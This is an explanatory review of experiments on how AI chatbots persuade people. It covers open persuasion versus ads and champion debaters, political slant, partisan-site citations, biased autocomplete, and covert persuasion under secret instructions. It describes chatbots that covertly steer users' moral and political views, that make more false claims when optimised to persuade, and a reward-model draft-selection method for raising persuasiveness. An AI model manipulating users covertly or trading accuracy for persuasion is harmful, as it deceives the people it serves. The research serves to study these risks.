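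The chatbots had more time to persuade than the advertisements did. A typical conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot, several times what a speaker can say in a minute. The experiment therefore shows that a conversation persuades more than a short advertisement, but not that a chatbot would persuade more than a video as long as the conversation. It also doesn't account for cost or reach, and a campaign can show an advertisement to people who would never agree to a conversation.

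A second experiment, in November 2025, compared four leading models, each arguing against participants' existing views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 3, with Grok 4 last. After adjusting for the control group, Claude changed the positions of 16.7% of participants on the minimum wage, and Grok changed the positions of 10.7%. All four models received equivalent instructions, so this gap reflects how their developers built them. The ranking is a year old, and newer models may rank differently.

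Despite their developers' safeguards, the chatbots carried out the persuasion task in every conversation of the first experiment and nearly every one of the second. In one exception, Claude declined to argue for its assigned side and discussed both.

### Compared with champion debaters

Until 2025, there was little evidence that chatbots were more persuasive than humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations between the two, which is practically nothing. Several of those studies used GPT-3, and many compared single written messages.

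Newer models in live conversations do better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss one of ten British policy questions by text with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary Prolific users to debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, and the best performers could win £1,000.

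| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific users | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research and some practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
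| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's own effect was 13 to 14 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It made them write more and cite more facts, but the improvement in their persuasiveness could have been due to chance.

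The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants thought the slower AI was more human-like, but said that they learned less from it and that its arguments were weaker.

The rules of the experiment may have made the humans less persuasive. They couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while waiting for a reply, both of which a real campaign worker can do. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade and communicated only in writing, so the results don't show that an AI would be more persuasive than a trusted friend or a canvasser at the door.

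### Why the developer's training matters more than the model's size

In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave all the models the same post-training, the stage that shapes how a model answers. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model added about 1.8 points to its persuasive effect. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness, so the company that can afford the most computing power may not have the most persuasive chatbot.

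The clearest example is a comparison of two versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers treat them as the same size and different only in post-training. The older version moved opinions by 8.6 points and the newer one by 11.8. In a direct comparison that adjusted for people's starting opinions, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. From the overall trend across models, the researchers predict that 100 times as much computing power as the largest current models use would add only 3.2 points.

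OpenAI's update therefore made its chatbot more persuasive by about as much as the trend would predict from a hundredfold increase in scale. The study gives no evidence that the company intended this. OpenAI doesn't publish what it changed, and training the model to give fuller answers could have made it more persuasive as a side effect. Users would have seen the same product name, ChatGPT, before and after the update. Researchers measured the 3.5-point difference by telling both versions to persuade people, so it doesn't show that the newer version was swaying people who used it for ordinary tasks.

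The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive on purpose. Their most successful method left the chatbot itself unchanged and used a reward model to choose among its draft replies:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade somebody, along with each person's opinion before and after.
2. They trained another copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to a given point and predict how far the person's opinion would move. This copy was the reward model.
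3. In new conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 different replies each time the participant wrote something. In the last of the three studies it drafted 20.
4. The reward model scored every draft by how much it expected that reply to change this participant's mind.
5. The participant saw only the draft with the highest score. The chatbot then waited for an answer and began again with a new set of drafts.

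Suppose a participant objects that free buses would cost too much. One draft reply might cite the savings from not collecting fares, another might describe a pensioner who can't afford to visit her family, and a third might concede the point and change the subject. If people with similar objections had changed their views most after reading about savings, the reward model would probably select the first draft.

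Selecting drafts with a reward model added 2.3 points on average to the persuasive effect of two openly available Llama models from Meta. The smaller one, which can run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to 9 and matched the older GPT-4o. Models from OpenAI and xAI gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that the choice made little difference. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations did not make them detectably more or less persuasive.

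A developer already has everything this method needs except a measure of what its users believe. The researchers asked people for their opinions before and after each conversation, but a developer would have to infer them from what users write.

### Facts work better than tailoring

Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring a chatbot's arguments to each user added 0.4 points to its persuasive effect on average. They tried three methods, and none added as much as one point. The most detailed used the person's age, gender, education, ideology, party and written reasons for their view. Tailoring had a clearer effect in the experiment with investors, whose personal details were probably more relevant to their decision than a voter's age is to defence spending.

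The wording of the instructions mattered more. The researchers compared a basic prompt, "Be as persuasive as you can", with prompts that described particular techniques. Telling the chatbot to present a lot of facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.34 points with the basic prompt to 10.60. Prompts to tell stories or appeal to what other people think were less effective. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the basic prompt: drawing out a person's views at length before arguing, and recasting the issue in terms of the person's moral values.

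Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. When Lin and colleagues barred their chatbot from using facts, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Chen and colleagues point out that this ban may have exaggerated the importance of facts, because a chatbot that can't mention any may also argue badly in other ways.

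Chen and colleagues also tested the facts-and-evidence prompt used by Hackenburg and colleagues and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but GPT-5's persuasive effect fell from 20.4 percentage points with a plain prompt to 11.0 with this one. They then had an AI rate the tactics used in 4,790 conversations. Persuasion was strongly associated with urging people to do something, such as contact a representative, but not with citing sources and numbers. This doesn't show that calls to action changed people's minds, because a chatbot may be more likely to make them to someone who is already being persuaded.

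Telling models to use more facts therefore does not reliably make every model more persuasive. The amount of information still seems to matter, because the AI lost its advantage over the debaters when the researchers slowed it to the debaters' pace, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Slowing it down also changed other things, including how much people enjoyed the conversation, but their ratings of how much they learned and how strong the arguments were fell the most.

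### More persuasion, less accuracy

A chatbot that makes 37 claims in 15 minutes will probably get some wrong. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings closely matched those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages, but it may have missed the kinds of errors it tends to make itself.

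Accuracy fell in most of the conditions that increased persuasion. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The update that made GPT-4o more persuasive also lowered its share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points. Choosing among drafts with the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

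The researchers also looked at the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, prompt, training and tailoring. These moved opinions by 15.9 points overall and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. In these conversations, the chatbots made an average of 22 claims, of which about 30% were inaccurate. The average conversation in the whole study had fewer than six claims, of which 16% were inaccurate.

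Falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason the chatbots were persuasive. To test this, the researchers told one model to make things up. It made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. According to Rand in Science News, a chatbot pushed to keep producing facts eventually runs out of good ones.

The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable. Training the Llama models on persuasive conversations made their claims about 5 percentage points more accurate without making the models less persuasive. In the debater study, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

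In the debater study, people who talked to the least accurate persuaders were hardly more likely than others to think that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were both associated with people feeling that they had learned a lot. A developer could therefore make its chatbot more convincing and less truthful in the same update without getting many complaints.

In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting their opponents, although all were told to stick to the facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the chatbots were reproducing imbalances in what the models had learned.

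### How much of the effect lasts

When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. About a third remained after a month in Lin and colleagues' American experiment. At those rates, a 10-point shift would shrink to 3 or 4 points, which could still matter if the conversation took place a few weeks before polling day.

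Most of the effect disappears over a longer period. In September 2026, the researchers questioned 2,782 participants from the debater study again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be chance. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. Hackenburg and colleagues had wondered whether the AI's long, rapid messages left people too little time to think, which should have made its effect less durable.

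These figures measure the effect of a single conversation on an issue. They can't show whether further conversations would restore an effect that had faded, add to it, or do nothing because everyone open to persuasion had already shifted their views.

### From opinions to actions

Signing a petition takes a little more effort than changing an answer in a survey. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The two experiments involved 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

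Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The researchers found no correlation between how much a chatbot changed opinions and how much it increased signing, either across 15 combinations of model and instructions or across eight persuasion strategies. With so few combinations and strategies to compare, they could have missed a moderate correlation.

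The facts-and-evidence prompt was among the best at changing opinions, but of the eight strategies it increased signatures the least, by 16.2 percentage points. A prompt that let the chatbot combine all the techniques increased them the most, by 23.7 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act also worked well.

Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already had. A chatbot could therefore help one side in an election by getting more of that side's supporters to act, even if it converted nobody. But voting takes more effort than filling in a web form, and none of these experiments measured turnout.

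In the debater study, participants could also give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average gift by 21p and professional fundraisers raised it by 7p. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's nor the fundraisers' earlier conversations had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

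### Moral judgements in Hong Kong

Political opinions may be easier to shift than a person's sense of right and wrong. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight kinds of behaviour from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). One behaviour was a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. After rating four of these, participants discussed them with a chatbot for five minutes each. After rating the other four, they talked about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs.

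The chatbot had secret instructions to make participants more lenient if they had rated the behaviour above 5 and stricter if they had rated it below 5. Among the 47 people who completed the follow-up, the average rating in the lenient condition fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. In the stricter condition, it rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, but that analysis had only 26 participants. The average for the neutral conversations barely changed.

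Choosing the direction this way creates a problem called regression to the mean. Someone who rates a behaviour unusually high today, perhaps because of a bad mood, will tend to rate it lower next time even without persuasion. Unusually low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. The chatbot was always pushing people in the direction their ratings would tend to drift anyway. In the neutral condition, high and low ratings were averaged together, so upward and downward drift could cancel out.

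Teng and colleagues tried to rule this out by splitting the neutral condition into high and low initial ratings. Immediately after the conversations, ratings had moved significantly more with the persuasive chatbot than in these matched comparisons, so the chatbot probably had an immediate effect. The evidence that it lasted is much weaker. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings in the neutral condition also fell, which narrowed the gap between people the chatbot had tried to make more lenient and people it had not tried to persuade. The comparison for stricter judgements relied on only about 20 people and was inconclusive.

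Five minutes spent considering why a manager might promote a relative could soften a person's judgement even if the chatbot took no side. The study can't rule this out, because its control conversations were about cats. Participants also rated both chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants didn't notice the influence. But those ratings don't show whether anyone noticed that one of the chatbots was steering them.

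### What the experiments assume

The larger political experiments give strong evidence that these conversations change what people say they believe. Researchers assigned participants at random, several teams found effects in different countries, and chatbots persuaded people towards both the left and the right. Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, but that would hardly explain a difference ten months later. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found a similarly clear effect of 0.36 standard deviations from a single overt conversation.

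But the participants were paid to engage. In the debater study, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, a long time to spend reading arguments for a policy you oppose. Waldron reports that Rand describes getting people to engage with a political chatbot at all as a high bar. People who would do so voluntarily may care more about politics than the average participant, and could be harder to persuade.

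The researchers also chose the topic. Most people have thought little about many of the 707 issues, so a few good arguments may be the first they have heard. In the first part of their study, Hackenburg and colleagues picked issues with moderate public support, so that opinions had room to move in either direction. Someone who raises a subject with a chatbot because it matters to them may already know the usual arguments.

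Finally, the chatbot argued for one side, and no one made the case for the other. In an election campaign, the same voter would also hear from the other side, from friends and from the news. If both parties used equally persuasive chatbots, much of their influence might cancel out. That would not happen if one developer's chatbot reached most voters and always argued for the same side, but a chatbot that did so openly would be easy to recognise.

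Even without opposition, the effect on a whole electorate could be small. If one voter in 20 had a conversation as persuasive as the AI's in the debater study, average opinion would move by about 0.6 points out of 100 that day. Ten months later, about 0.1 points of that shift would remain.

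## Does a politically slanted chatbot shift opinions without trying to?

A chatbot that openly argues for one side puts its users on guard. But people who ask a chatbot a political question usually want information or help with writing, and its answers may favour one side even though nobody has told it to persuade them. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates just before the American midterm elections of November 2026.

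In experiments, a few minutes with a slanted chatbot usually shift people's opinions somewhat towards its side. It is harder to tell how much of this shift comes from the slant and how much from learning about the subject.

### How researchers measure a slant

The simplest way to measure a chatbot's political lean is to give it a political quiz written for people, or to ask it how it would vote. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 18 models vote 100 times each in a simulated contest between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Sixteen of them chose Biden every time. But the researchers worded the question to prevent refusals, and a chatbot might refuse if an ordinary user asked. A forced choice can reveal a lean without showing how often it appears in normal answers.

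*Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 models with real people. The researchers told each model to pretend to be a member of Congress, a Supreme Court justice or a voter, then gave it questions that its real counterparts had already answered: 495 bills, 59 court cases, and 46 survey questions put to 60,000 Americans. For Congress and the court, they used a statistical method to map people and models, placing those who vote alike close together.

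The results depended on the comparison group. Among members of Congress, the models fell between the two parties on the main partisan scale, but on another scale, which mostly reflects civil rights and social justice, the median model was more liberal than 86% of congressional Democrats. Most models fell between the liberal and conservative justices. Among voters, the models were closest to people who call themselves strong Democrats. One likely reason is that members of Congress mostly vote with their party, which leaves a wide gap in the middle for a model whose answers match sometimes one side and sometimes the other. Ordinary voters fill that gap, so the same model looks further to the left when compared with them.

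A third method is to have readers rate the slant, and *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. They perceived the strongest left-leaning slant in OpenAI's models, followed by xAI's, though the study predates xAI's July 2025 rewrite of Grok's instructions. They perceived the least slant in Google's models, which were on average indistinguishable from neutral.

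Ratings are useful because they cover whole answers, including their tone. But readers may mistake an unwelcome fact for bias, and they won't notice when an answer leaves out an argument they have never heard. Andrew Hall, who co-wrote the study, acknowledges that an answer people see as neutral may not be correct.

The methods disagree partly because they measure different things: the position a model takes when it has to choose, how far its views are from those of some group of people, and the impression its answers make. None of them measures how much a chatbot changes its answers to suit the user, as ChatGPT and Grok did with simulated users of different political views.

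### Extreme positions behind a moderate average

Aldahoul and colleagues found that many models appear moderate only because their liberal answers on some issues and conservative answers on others average out. Mistral Nemo, from the French company Mistral, gave strongly liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on gun control and the police. GPT-4o was the most consistent. On nearly every issue, its answers were about as liberal as those of strong Democrats, or more so.

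To measure consistency, the researchers scored each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1, and calculated how much the scores varied:

variance = 1 − (average score)²

The typical model took one side about as consistently as strong partisans did. Consistency was measured by the variance of the answers, which is 0 for always taking the same side and 1 for splitting evenly. Strong partisans averaged 0.6, equivalent to giving about 82% of answers on one side, and the median voter scored about 0.8, equivalent to about 72%. A different statistical method made most of the models look less consistent than the median voter, so this ranking is uncertain.

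"Extreme" here also means only that the models were one-sided on these issues. The survey had about six questions per issue, each with only two possible answers. A model that picks the conservative answer to all six ends up to the right of the average strong Republican, because that average includes people who disagree with their party on some questions. The test couldn't show whether the models would defend fervent or unusual positions.

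An auditor who looks only at a chatbot's overall score could approve a model that leans heavily to one side on immigration, as long as it leans to the other side on guns. Opposing slants also make the effect on elections harder to predict, since a chatbot like Mistral Nemo might help the Democrats on one issue and the Republicans on another.

### Tests of newer chatbots

Developers have replaced most of the models in these studies. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports more recent political quizzes of seven chatbots, two of them openly political. Only Grok had changed much in response to the new politics in Washington.

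In a larger test in 2026, the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and experts judged the complete answers. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error.

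The 90% figure combines different kinds of failure, including a clear partisan lean and citing a foreign state-controlled outlet, according to anchorchange's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*. Its author is one of Forum AI's experts. The figure doesn't show how often the answers leaned to one side, or which side they favoured. Apart from developers' own tests of even-handedness, the best detailed measurements of slant therefore come from models that are at least a year old.

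### Chatbots that researchers made partisan

To isolate the effect of a slant, researchers need to compare a slanted chatbot with a neutral one that is otherwise alike. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) created liberal, conservative and neutral versions of a chatbot. They found that people moved towards the slant of the version they used, even when that slant went against their own party.

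The researchers recruited 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans in the United States and randomly assigned them to one of the three chatbots, all built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Hidden text in front of each message gave the partisan versions their slant and included specific instructions for some topics. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI, but not that it might be biased.

In the opinion task, participants learned about two obscure subjects, one that conservatives tend to support, such as covenant marriage (a marriage that is harder to dissolve), and one that liberals tend to support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900 (a law on wildlife trade). They used the chatbot much like a search engine. About 81% began by asking what the subject was, and only about 6% asked for the chatbot's opinion.

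Fisher and colleagues compared each partisan chatbot with the neutral one, separately for each party and type of topic. Five of the eight comparisons showed a significant shift towards the chatbot's slant. The largest shifts came when the conservative chatbot discussed topics that liberals support. In that case, the odds of a larger move in the conservative direction were about four times as high as with the neutral chatbot, for both parties.

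The liberal chatbot made neither party more favourable to the liberal subjects than the neutral chatbot did, because the neutral one had already moved both parties in that direction. The neutral chatbot had come out as centrist on a standard political quiz and had refused to take a side on 76% of its questions. Perhaps people liked the Lacey Act once they knew what it did, but even so, the result shows that a chatbot can look neutral on a quiz and still change opinions.

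The budget task was closer to asking for advice. Participants played a city mayor and divided money between four areas. The chatbot commented on their plan, and they discussed it with the chatbot before submitting a final version. The table gives the average change in each area's share of the budget, in percentage points, for people whose chatbot had the opposite politics to their own.

| Area | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
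|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

The Democrats and the Republicans each moved about 8% of the budget towards their opponents' priorities. But this figure measures change from their original plans, and some people who talked to the neutral chatbot also changed their plans. Both groups differed clearly from the neutral chatbot's users on education. The Democrats also differed from them on veterans, and the Republicans on public safety.

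Of the people who used a partisan chatbot, 54% recognised afterwards that it was biased, but their opinions seemed to shift as much as those of people who didn't. People who said they knew more than average about AI shifted less on some measures. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because the groups were small and the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice bias or to know about AI.

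This is good evidence that a slant can influence people who only asked for information or feedback. But the researchers built in a strong slant. The liberal chatbot took a side on every question of the political quiz, which no major developer's chatbot would do without special instructions. The experiment also used an old model and measured opinions only immediately after the conversation.

### Chatbots with a slant of their own

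Potter and colleagues' 2024 experiment was an early attempt to measure the effect of models' existing slant. It took place while Biden was still the expected Democratic candidate. Of 935 registered American voters, 695 exchanged five messages with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo about the candidates' policies, while the other 240 wrote down their own thoughts on political questions. The researchers told the chatbots to discuss the policies but not to persuade anyone. All three still favoured Biden, even with Trump supporters.

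Participants divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after the task. Compared with the people who only wrote, those who had talked to a chatbot gave Biden between 1.5 and 2.3 points more, depending on the model. Trump supporters raised Biden's share from 8.1 to 10.6 points, and nearly 20% of them became less favourable to Trump. Biden supporters started just as close to the other end of the scale but stayed at about 93, so having more room to move towards the middle than away from it probably doesn't explain the Trump supporters' shift.

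A stronger slant did not always have a stronger effect. Llama 3 favoured Biden the most, yet it moved Trump supporters by only 0.8 points, compared with 3.5 for Claude and 3.3 for GPT-4. Some Trump supporters complained about the bias and became more loyal to Trump, while others said that a fair answer had changed their minds. Llama 3 had the largest effect on people who started out undecided. Potter and colleagues suggest that information people hadn't known may have contributed.

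In early 2025, Aldahoul and colleagues tested the models' own slants on separate issues. They asked 1,500 people whether they supported four policies. For each policy, a randomly chosen group first had to spend at least three minutes with a chatbot. Each chatbot ran on a model that had given extreme answers on that issue in the earlier tests, but it had no instructions to argue for them. About two-thirds of people's messages requested information, and only 3.5% asked for the chatbot's position.

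Talking to the chatbot made people 5 percentage points more likely to give the same answer as the model, although they never saw its answer. The effect was largest on the police (8 points) and immigration (7 points). The researchers had expected the effect to be weaker in people who followed politics closely, but they found no difference by political interest, news consumption or experience with chatbots.

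These two experiments are closer to everyday use than Fisher and colleagues' study, but neither included a neutral chatbot. An accurate and balanced conversation about police funding might also have moved people's answers in the same direction. In the 2025 experiment, people without a chatbot typically answered within 16 seconds, while those with one spent nearly four minutes, so extra thought could also explain some of the difference. Choosing the most one-sided model for each issue probably made the effect larger than it would be with a typical chatbot.

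The studies that can isolate the effect of a slant used an artificial one. The two studies of real slants can't separate the slant's effect from that of the information that came with it, and neither measured whether the change in opinion lasted. Together, the studies make it likely that ordinary chatbots have some influence of this kind, but they don't establish how much.

### Two accurate answers that favour different sides

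A slanted answer need not contain anything false. Suppose a country has a national income of $2,000 billion and spends $60 billion of it on defence. The government wants to add $6 billion, and a user asks a chatbot about the plan. It might give either of these answers:

- The increase would cost 0.3% of national income. It would replace ageing equipment that soldiers depend on for their safety.
- The increase would raise the defence budget by 10%. The same money would pay 100,000 teachers $60,000 each for a year.

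If the equipment is old, a fact-checker would approve both answers. But the same $6 billion looks small as 0.3% and large as 10%. The answers also connect the spending to different values, and each leaves out the other's main point. A user who reads about soldiers may next ask which equipment is the oldest, while a user who reads about teachers may ask what else the money could buy. After a few such questions, the two users will have learned different things about the same plan.

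*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* tested this kind of framing with American defence spending. Three chatbots had the same accurate budget information, but one framed it in favour of cuts, one in favour of increases, and one stayed neutral. Participants' preferences diverged in line with the framing. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to steer people, so this slant was artificial too.

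Framing did not work on everyone. About a third of the conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favoured cuts hardened their original position, as did more than half of the liberals who talked to the one that favoured increases. But in Fisher and colleagues' experiment, people often moved towards a chatbot with the opposite politics. The results may differ because covenant marriage, unlike defence spending, is an unfamiliar issue. The defence study lost 178 of its 514 recruits, so its results are less certain.

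Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 classify the conversations about the city budget and found signs of framing. All three chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, but they stressed different aspects of the budget. The conservative chatbot talked more about security and citizens' safety, while the liberal one talked more about fairness and equality.

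Omissions are harder for readers to notice. When the Stanford team behind the user ratings asked a model from the Chinese company Alibaba whether the United States should keep the death penalty, the model answered that abolishing it "promotes fairness". Harrison notes that the answer mentioned neither victims' families nor the possibility that executions deter crime. Readers of both parties rated many such answers as slanted, but they already knew the usual arguments about the death penalty. They might not have known what was missing from an answer about a local zoning rule.

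Chatbots can also omit information by refusing to answer. Potter and colleagues asked their 18 models about the drawbacks of each candidate's policies on 45 topics. The models refused 35.6% of the time for Biden and 16.9% for Trump. When asked about the benefits, they refused slightly more often for Trump and wrote roughly 16% more words on Biden's policies. Each refusal might look like ordinary caution, so the pattern is only visible across many answers.

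Potter and colleagues compared three of these models with their versions from before post-training. The earlier versions favoured Biden less, and the earlier version of Mixtral split its votes almost evenly. Post-training therefore seems to have strengthened the lean, perhaps without developers intending it, although the researchers couldn't identify which part of post-training was responsible.

### Partisan websites in the answers

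A chatbot that searches the web can also pick up a slant from the pages it finds. In September 2026, two analysts at NewsGuard, an organisation that assesses the reliability of news sources, described an audit of this in Politico. The audit covered seven chatbots and 12 "pink slime" sites, which are partisan websites that pose as independent local news outlets. Six of the sites were on the left and six on the right.

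The chatbots cited at least one of the sites in 48.2% of their 168 answers, according to results quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026). That rate ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT (17 of 24 answers) to 29.2% for Grok (7 of 24). With only 24 answers per chatbot, the ranking of chatbots with similar rates means little. Only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan, and in 7.7% of the answers, the text cited no other kind of source.

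The chatbots cited left-leaning sites about three times as often as right-leaning ones. The analysts point out that the left-leaning sites published far more, which may explain the gap without any bias in the chatbots. The analysts also based their questions on stories the sites had covered, so the figure of nearly half applies to subjects on which a partisan article was available, not to political questions in general.

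Reporters at the American broadcaster NPR found a similar problem in races for the House of Representatives, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). When they asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, it listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon looks like a local news site, but all 16 of its stories were about McCann. It was one of ten sites that each promoted a single Democrat, and ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those in the test. NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites.

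Huo (2026) reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that Google's products avoided promoting the same sites. A developer's rules for choosing sources can therefore affect how much slant reaches users, even if the slant comes from outsiders who have learned how chatbots select sources.

Chatbots don't always do worse than search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an earlier test, found that chatbots failed less often than search engines and cited state-controlled media at similar rates. None of these audits measured whether the citations changed anybody's vote.

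### Suggestions that finish the user's sentence

Some AI tools influence the user's own words. An autocomplete writing assistant, for example, suggests how a sentence might continue, and the writer can accept the suggestion or keep typing. In an early experiment for *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some participants an assistant configured to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the participants' posts, as assessed by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

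Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others extended the work in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in March 2026. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, Science News reports in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

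Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that opinions shifted by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. On a scale from 0 to 100, that would be about 12 points, as much as some chatbots shift opinions by arguing openly. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different issues and people.

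Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that warning some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and others afterwards, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. This surprised Williams-Ceci, because such warnings have protected people against misinformation in other research. Most participants did not notice that their opinions were changing.

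*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. The researchers observed that suggestions drew writers' attention to a particular angle while they were still forming an opinion. Writers then adapted the AI's text to their own tone and added their experiences and reasoning. A warning about the assistant would then have to make them doubt an argument they had partly built themselves. The study wasn't designed to prove cause and effect, so this remains a hypothesis.

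In the experiments with partisan assistants, the researchers chose the slant and had all participants write about the disputed issue. Routine emails give an assistant few chances to bring up the death penalty, and a commercial assistant may not lean so consistently to one side.

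## Could a company steer its ordinary users without being noticed?

A developer that wanted to change public opinion would have to work within conversations that users start for their own reasons, since it couldn't pay millions of people to argue with its chatbot. It would also have to be discreet. When Grok brought up "white genocide" in replies about baseball in May 2025, users noticed almost at once.

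In the summer of 2026, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested a subtler approach, trying to persuade people covertly over two months. They report in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that this moved people's opinions about a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation.

### A chatbot with a secret instruction

The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and file uploads, so people could use it instead of ChatGPT or Claude. It ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants could import a summary of their preferences from another chatbot they already used.

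For the first four weeks, participants got used to the service by doing tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active participants to three groups:

- **Hidden persuasion (1,422 people).** For eight weeks, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against the participant's view on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
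- **Ordinary chatbot (1,106 people).** Nothing changed.
- **One open conversation (632 people).** Participants used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. In the final survey, they then had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued against their view throughout.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or automation. Supporters got arguments against it, opponents got arguments for it, and the researchers chose a side at random for neutral participants.

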